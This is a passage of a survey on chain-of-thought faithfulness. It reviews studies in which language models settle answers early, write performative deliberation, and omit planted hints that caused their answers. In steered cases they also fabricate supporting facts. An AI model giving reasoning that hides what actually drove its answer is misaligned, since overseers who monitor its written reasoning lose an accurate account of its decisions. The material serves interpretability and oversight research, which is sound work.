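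One model might settle on True before writing out the annotators' facts about the horse, while another might reach True only by writing them. RORA would give the two identical texts the same score, and NSG would also be the same if both models gave the same answers to the changed questions. To find out which model's answer depended on its text, a researcher has to interfere with the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

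## Chains of thought written after the answer is settled

A model's written reasoning can inform a reader even when it comes too late to affect the answer. Researchers investigate when a model settled on its answer by reading the answer from its internal activations, by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer at once, or by changing the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer. They often find the answer early, sometimes before the first word of reasoning. But an early answer does not prove that the reasoning had no effect, because a model can lean towards an answer and still need the reasoning to check it.

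### Why a model might decide first

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, argue that deciding first is an efficient use of limited computation. If a model is already confident of an answer, deriving it from scratch gains little. The model may also be right to discount reasoning that contradicts its first answer. Suppose its first answers are right 95% of the time, its written derivations are right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the first answer is right about twice as often as the derivation. A model that keeps its first answer will usually be correct, but the written reasoning won't be why it gave that answer.

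Training data may encourage the same habit. Many questions come with verified answers but few come with worked reasoning, so developers often show a language model the answer and have it write the missing steps. An early example is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. The method trains a model on its own successful reasoning. When the model got a training question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there, a step they called rationalization.

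Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, study a current version of this practice. One model writes reasoning R for a question Q with the answer A in view, and a student model learns to produce similar reasoning from the question alone. Peng and colleagues measure how strongly R depends on A in three ways. The simplest, lexical anchoring, counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier each next token (a word or part of a word) is to predict for a model that can see the answer:

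T = average over tokens of [ H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far) ]

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much of the uncertainty about the answer the finished reasoning removes. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer:

P = [ ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ] / [ −ℓ(A | Q) ]

If the answer takes 2 bits per token to encode given only the question, and 0.5 bits given the reasoning too, P is 0.75. A sound derivation can also score highly.

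One remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this with a method that makes the model write an abstract plan first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". They scored dependence on the answer and rescaled the scores against reference texts, with lower scores meaning less dependence.

| Instruction to the model that sees the answer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
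|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced the vocabulary the text shared with the answer, but made the text's wording depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear because they were told not to. The analogy is speculative, but the scores show that removing the answer's words from a text does not remove the answer's influence.

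It is less clear that such data harm the student. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, solved 70.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before this training and 33.3% after it. With a version of the planning method, it solved 44.2% after training. Peng and colleagues blame a confident, linear style that fails when the answer is unknown. But they also note that the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, which could explain much of the fall. They directly compared the two kinds of training data only on a benchmark of chat requests, where students scored 44.0 with answer-visible reasoning and 45.2 with ordinary reasoning. It is plausible that such data lead students to settle their answers earlier, but none of these results shows it.

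### How far the answer runs ahead of the text

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. It studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open-weight reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The questions all had four options and came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

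The first method was a probe trained to predict the model's own final choice, right or wrong, from its activations. An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activation at a single token, averaged only 32% accuracy on MMLU over the whole of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. An attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to combine, reached 88%. The second method was forced answering, in which Boppana and colleagues cut the reasoning off, inserted the opening of an answer, and recorded the probability of each option. In the third method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the unfinished text and either named the option the reasoning model seemed to have chosen or responded "N/A".

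On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could identify a choice. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarised this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near zero in the table means that the reader's accuracy rose at about the same rate as the probe's or the forced answer's.

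| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Their explanation is that most MMLU questions require only recall, while GPQA questions require several steps that the model has to work through in writing. Results from smaller models support this, since a small model may have to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory. On the same MMLU questions, the answer was less readable at the start of the chain of thought in versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters than in the full model with 671 billion. The contrast between the datasets is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figures for GPQA are about half those for MMLU.

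Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps deliberating in writing without disclosing an answer it already holds with confidence. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted one option with over 90% confidence from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. At step 38 the model began writing about the differences in Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

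The size of the gap depends partly on the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told their reader, Gemini, not to solve the question, to treat a neutral discussion of the options as no evidence, and to respond "N/A" when in doubt. A model that reviews four options before naming one will therefore produce a gap even if the review is useful. The gap measures what the model has not yet disclosed, which matters to anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning, but it does not measure how much work remains.

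Another possibility is that the probe solves the question itself instead of reading the model's choice. Boppana and colleagues trained a control probe on random labels, and it performed near chance, but this doesn't settle the matter because random labels could not have taught it to answer questions. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) provide better evidence against this possibility in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the same kind of probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

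### When the answer stops changing

Forced answering after every sentence gives a record of how the answer develops. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used it to locate the sentence after which a model's confidence rises most. If pᵢ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after i sentences, this "commitment boundary" is:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

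In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged abruptly. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. On mathematics, logic and science problems, Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models often wrote that they were rechecking or doubting their answer, but their confidence in it stayed high.

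Scalena and colleagues excluded cases where the model was already right without any reasoning, so their results do not show how common those cases are. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included them. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during the reasoning on only 32% of questions, averaged over four kinds of task. It never changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions, and it almost never changed when the task was to choose a software tool. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

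Arithmetic word problems give the opposite result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test of two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On problems they eventually got right, the models could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. They had to calculate intermediate results first, so those answers cannot have been settled at the start.

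Unlike probing, forced answering gives the model a little more computation, which it may use to work out an answer it did not have a moment earlier. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model could answer correctly at that point, not that it had already settled on the answer. The interruption can also make the model perform worse. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not.

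### Changing the answer from inside

If an early signal determines the answer, changing the signal should change the answer. Cox and colleagues tested this on five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. Each of the four tasks asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

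Their probe is simple. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning began, averaged it over the training questions the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no":

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and w. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column shows how much accuracy improved when the models wrote out their reasoning instead of answering directly.

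| Task | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social norms | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues point out that the probe works best where reasoning helps least, as one would expect if models settle easy answers early and work out harder ones in writing. On the sports task, however, the probe could predict the final answer well even though writing out the reasoning improved accuracy almost as much as it did on logical deduction.

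To steer the answer, they added a multiple of w to the model's activations at every token it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding an equally long vector in a random unrelated direction did. They then had GPT-5 mini classify the reasoning in cases where steering had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Sometimes the reasoning included a made-up fact that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning remained correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

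Cox and colleagues argue that when a model states a false fact that supports its answer, its reasoning is intact but directed toward a fixed conclusion. In a random sample of 200 classified texts, however, only 47 had false premises that supported the answer. Another 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had false premises that did not support it, which suggests that steering often just disrupted the reasoning.

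The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". This would explain a correct argument followed by a contradictory answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. Until someone does this, the experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that an early decision normally influences it.

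Steering was much less effective on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering reversed barely more answers than steering in a random direction did. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model's answer depend more on its chain of thought.

That may not hold for every decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool. A linear probe could often predict the decision before the reasoning began, and steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. Together with the stable tool choices that Datta and colleagues observed, this suggests that reasoning models settle some choices of action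 early, even when they have to work out answers to harder questions.

Researchers can also remove a signal instead of adding one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes deleting the direction associated with the answer token from the model's activations. In a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning dataset. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, it did so in up to 23% of cases on mathematics problems. The direction evidently affects the output, but deleting it may also impair the model's ability to write an answer it has already worked out.

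### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by asking the same question with and without a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that models could write plausible reasoning for an answer without mentioning the feature of the prompt that had influenced it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When these models used a hint, their rate of disclosing it was often below 20%. They disclosed direct suggestions more often than hints hidden in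 the question's metadata.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked whether activations reveal the influence of a hint that the text omits. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four multiple-choice datasets, with three kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, and a tag in the prompt that marked one choice as correct. They sorted the responses by comparing each answer with the one the model gave without a hint.

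| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same different option |

An overseer who sees only the hinted response can't tell from the final choice whether the answer is motivated or aligned. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained probes to separate the two, some on activations from before the reasoning and others on activations from its end. For comparison, they gave GPT-5 nano the prompt, the complete reasoning and the answer, and had it rate how likely it was that the hint had changed the answer. The probes used before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Those used at the end did better than GPT-5 nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

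In a harder version of the task, the early probe also had to separate motivated responses from resistant ones. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, so it could predict a model's susceptibility to a hint better than chance, but far from reliably.

The comparison favours the probes somewhat. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded responses containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", which removed the cases easiest for a reader to identify. GPT-5 nano is also a small model and, unlike the probes, was not trained on labelled examples. The results show that activations contain information about undisclosed influence, but a stronger reader might close some of the gap.

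Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had not followed the hint, so an option can be readable in the activations without being the model's choice. In one test on Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. The dip doesn't show that the model had lost the hint, because these probes read one token at a time and the model can still attend to the prompt.

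### Pairs of opposite questions

A model that hides the influence of a planted hint may not rationalize in ordinary use. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided hints by asking reversed versions of the same question in separate conversations, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one answer should be "yes". Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and wrote a superficially coherent argument each time.

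Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "no" again when the rivers are reversed. Each argument might look sound on its own, perhaps because the model gives a different length for the same river in each. A single contradiction could be an accident, since a model that doesn't know the lengths may guess differently each time. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for systematic patterns, such as a bias towards "no" on a whole type of question. If the facts in the arguments change to fit that bias, the bias explains the answers better than the facts do. Arcuschin and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization.

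The method needs no access to activations, so anyone who can query a model can use it. It can show that the stated reasons vary with the answer, but it can't show when the model chose that answer. The bias could settle the answer as "no" before the model writes its first word, or it could influence which facts the model recalls as it writes. A model with consistent answers can also rationalize undetected, for instance if it always favours the more famous river and invents lengths to match.

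### A readable answer may not be a decision

Cox and colleagues doubt that their probe detects a signal meaning "my answer is no". When they looked at which words the probe's direction makes more likely, they found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A sentence about a soldier using an iPhone in the Second World War might activate this concept as soon as the model reads it. They think it is reasonable to call the concept a pre-committed answer if it is enough to determine the answer. But a competent reader would also recognise an impossibility before explaining it. Reasoning that then identifies the iPhone as the problem may correctly describe the basis of the judgment, even though the judgment came first.

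A probe may also detect a word that the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the model considers several candidates by name. They looked at the activations of Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In an exploratory experiment, they replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed only 0.5% of the time.

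This does not explain away the early answers on MMLU. Han and colleagues used a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, and could read the final answer much more easily than the option the model was about to mention. The probe beat the baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option by letter. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed, so nobody yet knows which one matters.

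Even a genuine early leaning can change. Scalena and colleagues recorded many cases where a model was confident of one answer and later replaced it. Different attempts at the same mathematics problem tended to pass through the same intermediate answers, which suggests that these are stages of the work and not noise. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point tested. In that work, probes could read parts of the calculation early, but the model's answer usually became stable only near the end of its reasoning.

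### Checking a guess is real work

A chain of thought can be useful even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first guesses are right on 90 of 100 questions, and its reasoning corrects five of the ten errors and changes nothing else. The reasoning halves the error rate, but a perfect probe for the first guess would still predict the final answer 95% of the time, which might lead an auditor to conclude that the reasoning was almost entirely for show. On the 90 questions where the first guess was right, the model could not know in advance that checking would find no error.

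Boppana and colleagues found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for the answer, but a small part corrected mistakes.

Boppana and colleagues also checked whether expressions of doubt were performative. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These responses contained about 20 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the rest. Written doubt is more common when the model is internally uncertain, but it also appears when the model is not. Individual expressions of doubt did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

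### When the text changes the model's confidence

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step in three types of model. They used commonsense, law-school admission, science and similar questions, mostly from datasets on which earlier work had found that written reasoning helps little. Instruction-tuned models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so in 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, changed theirs in 65%.

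The instruction-tuned models were usually about as confident at the start as at the end, except on difficult science questions. The distilled models started out uncertain, and their confidence often rose sharply near the last step. The reinforcement-trained models changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but more of their changes were corrections. In one, QwQ-32B, confidence moved noticeably during the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same, so the model may have considered alternatives and then returned to its first choice.

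*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when their initial belief was strong. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak. An auditor who treats an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness would therefore often suspect the wrong cases.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the same separation when they added hints. If a hint had settled the answer in advance, confidence in the hinted option should have been high from the start. In some distilled models, confidence instead rose during reasoning that never mentioned the hint, so the text helped lead the model to its answer while omitting an important cause. In the reinforcement-trained models, confidence in the hinted option was high and stable throughout, even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In those cases, the model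 accurately explained its choice but had made it before the reasoning began.

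## Removing and altering reasoning steps to see whether the answer depends on them

If a reasoning step is a real premise, changing it should change the answer in the direction the new content implies. Researchers therefore delete, corrupt or reword steps and compare the new answer with the old one. If the answer changes to match the altered text, it depends on that text, but the text may still contain no reasons. For example, a model that copies its answer from the sentence "The answer is True" depends completely on that sentence, even though the sentence only states the conclusion.

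### One altered number

Suppose a language model works out 17 × 6 as the pupil did. It writes 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, then 60 + 42 = 102. A researcher changes the 42 to 52, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines two pure ways to continue. Let e₁ be the question (17 × 6), e₂ the written working (60 + 42) and f̂₂ the model's next line:

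Stepwise reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂)

Skip-step reasoning: f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁)

Here f₂ is the correct calculation from the written working, and f is the correct calculation from the question. Both give 102 for the original text, so a reader can't tell from that text which one produced the answer. After the change, stepwise reasoning gives 112 and skip-step reasoning still gives 102. Real models also behave in other ways, and each outcome has more than one possible explanation.

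| Continuation | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| 60 + 52 = 112 | The model calculates from the written number, or it had 102 internally and let the text overrule it. |
| 102, without comment | The model already knew the answer, worked out 7 × 6 again from the question, or treated 52 as a slip. |
| "Wait, 7 × 6 is 42", then 102 | The model read the step and checked it, so the text mattered even though the error did not spread. |
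| 97, or some other number | The change disrupted the reasoning, or the model made an unrelated mistake. |

If the model still answers 102 without writing out its working, the original working may still have been an accurate report. The model may have multiplied 7 by 6 internally and written down the result, without needing the written copy to reach its answer.

Models also correct errors without saying so when nobody has altered their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16. The model then finds the perimeter using the correct value of 13, which cannot have come from the written 16, and never mentions the discrepancy.

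### Four early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced most of the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences.

The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and makes the model answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after a certain sentence, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest.

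In the inserted-mistake test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the first model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, one of the options. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The error lowered the answer, which is the right direction, but the written reasoning does not explain why the model chose 4.67%.

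The other two tests check for information that a reader can't see. In the paraphrase test, a model rewords the beginning of the chain and the original model writes the rest. If accuracy fell, that would suggest the exact wording carried a code. The filler test replaces the chain with a row of dots. If the dots improved accuracy, the model would probably be using the extra tokens for calculations it does not write down. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy and the dots did not raise it, so neither a code nor hidden computation seemed to explain why reasoning helped this model.

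Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests by plotting how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the chain was left intact. The table gives the area above that curve, which would be zero if the answer never changed.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
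| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Answers can evidently depend on reasoning that isn't useful. The answers to logic questions depended on the reasoning more than those on most other tasks, but the reasoning hardly improved their accuracy. On text completion, the model made additional errors because it relied on its reasoning.

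*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later version of the filler test that replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This version compares the answers with and without reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did when they studied model size, and no longer tests for hidden computation. On seven of the eight tasks, their 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than their 175-billion-parameter model, and they concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully.

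### Ability and prior belief

How often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning partly measures its ability, because two correct answers to the same question must be the same. If a model is right 95% of the time either way, its answers will match on at least 90% of questions, even if it worked out every reasoned answer step by step.

Weak models can also agree with themselves for an unrelated reason. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found that some small models simply preferred a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the agreement rate by a second rate:

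U = (share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning) / (share with the same letter after shuffling the options)

For the second rate, the model answers without reasoning both times. The correction sharply reduced small models' scores, but the corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 compared with 0.025 before.

The formula itself produces part of that correlation. A model that always picks A has a score of 1, because both rates are 100%. A model that always picks the correct option also gives matching answers every time, but after a random shuffle of four options it picks the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its score is 4. Neither score depends on how the model uses its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness. They also suspect that capable models store the content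 of the steps in their weights and can use it without writing it out.

The strength of the model's prior belief is a related confound. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* estimates it from the entropy of the probabilities a model gives the options before any reasoning. Low entropy means a strong belief. In one experiment, Mistral-7B answered commonsense questions after reading reasoning by OLMo2-7B that supported a different answer from Mistral's own. Mistral adopted that answer 51% of the time when its own belief was strong, 72% when it was moderate and 83% when it was weak. On questions about social situations, the figures were 38%, 57% and 70%.

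A text may change a model's answer to one question and leave its answer to another unchanged only because the model was already more certain of the second. Comparing questions on which the model's initial answers have similar entropy would remove much of this effect.

### Errors spread when the question is hard

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the altered-number experiment on a large scale. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, a changed number led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it did so 64.5% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 12% and 78%.

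The size of the error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it and adding 3. The position of the change mattered more, with early changes producing wrong answers 33.5% of the time and late ones 22.5%, across all the tasks and kinds of alteration tested.

They describe easy reasoning as decorative and hard reasoning as load-bearing, but they accept that a model that ignores a planted error may still have reported its calculation faithfully. Their labels for the other outcomes are also uncertain. A language model judged whether each response corrected the error openly or bypassed it silently, and its judgments depended heavily on its instructions. Across four sets of instructions, the share of recovered answers labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers did not change.

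A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer errors after the changes, between 2.7% and 16.8% depending on the dataset. Jia and Mu attribute this to checking behavior that the model learned through reasoning training. However, they altered the solution that the model writes after its main block of thinking, so it may already have reached its answer by then.

### Erasing a step from the weights

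Deleting a step such as "people can ride horses" from the written reasoning does not remove that knowledge from the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove each step from the model itself.

They had a model write its reasoning, split it into sentences, and trained a separate copy of the model to make each sentence less probable. The training affected only content words, such as nouns and verbs, and one set of weights in each layer that is thought to store facts. Each altered copy then answered the question directly, with no reasoning in view. The main score for a step r is the probability that the original answer y loses:

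Score(r) = p(y | original model) − p(y | model without r)

A model damaged by the erasure would also change its answers, so they checked each copy on 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, between 95% and 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and general knowledge scores hardly changed. The table shows the share of questions on which erasing at least one step changed the answer, alongside results from an inserted-mistake test on the same questions.

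| Model | School science: erased | School science: mistake | StrategyQA: erased | StrategyQA: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.6% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4% | 31.1% | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0% | 31.6% | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39.1% | 27.6% | 22.2% | 49.7% |

Erasure usually revealed more dependence than planting a mistake did. The clearest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where erasure also worked least well, reducing the probability of the targeted steps by only 19%.

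Tutek and colleagues point out that the answer may stay the same for three reasons: the training may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower limit on faithfulness.

A changed answer shows that the model relies on the knowledge a step expresses, but not that writing the step helped, because the model answers without writing anything. A model could choose its answer from that knowledge, write an accurate explanation afterwards and still pass this test, whereas truncation would class the same explanation as post-hoc. How much a step mattered to the answer was only weakly related to how well people thought it supported the answer, with a correlation of 0.15.

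### Resampling a sentence

A gentler intervention lets the model write its own replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence kept and 100 from the point just before it. They then compared the final answers, using only replacements T whose meaning differed from S:

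Importance(S) = D_KL( p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored highest, above those that recalled facts or calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many bits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666 in binary. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion and could not answer any better than before.

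Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a similar score for Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The value V of a partial chain is the chance that the model, continuing from there, ends with the same answer as the original. The score of a step a after text s is the change it makes:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

Each value is an estimate from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two remarks about a possible mistake, the first about the problem setup and the second about the coordinates of a point. The first had no effect, but the second exposed a sign error and raised the value from about 52% to 94%. Steps with a clear effect were rare, and fewer responses contained any on easy datasets. Language models that read the text were poor at identifying these steps, and special training helped much more on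 responses with wrong answers than on those with correct ones.

Resampling finds steps that change the outcome of a chain of reasoning, but it can miss steps the answer depends on. If a model always writes 7 × 6 = 42 at the same point, the step does not change the estimated chance of a correct answer, so it scores zero. The model may still need that step to reach 102. Du and colleagues report that the share of responses already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on. They interpret this as problems "effectively solved before the response begins". But each estimate comes from letting the model finish its reasoning, so the increase could equally mean that the reasoning reliably leads to the correct answer.

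### Step scores for larger reasoning models

Most of these experiments used small models because generating hundreds of continuations per chain takes a lot of compute. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) covers eleven models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and measures each step's causal contribution to the final prediction with a "true thinking score". In Kimi-K2.6, a large reasoning model, more than 30% of the steps on competition mathematics scored 0.005 or less. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance across the models.

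That result supports the score, which identified steps the models could do without. It is consistent with Scalena and colleagues' finding that stopping at the commitment boundary shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of performance. Some of the discarded steps may still have been useful checks.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) intervenes on a model's parameters instead of its text. It disturbs the computation underlying a step and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. This could detect a calculation that the model performs even if the written step is removed. As with erasure, the score is reliable only if the intervention is well targeted, since a disturbance that spreads to other computations would make an unimportant step look important.

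### Redundant steps, repairs and unnatural edits

Long reasoning chains often repeat the same step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing one step while leaving the rest intact had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. If a chain contains 7 × 6 = 42 twice, removing either copy changes nothing, so a test that removes one step at a time would wrongly class both as unnecessary. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also deletes all the text after the altered step, which removes later copies but not earlier ones.

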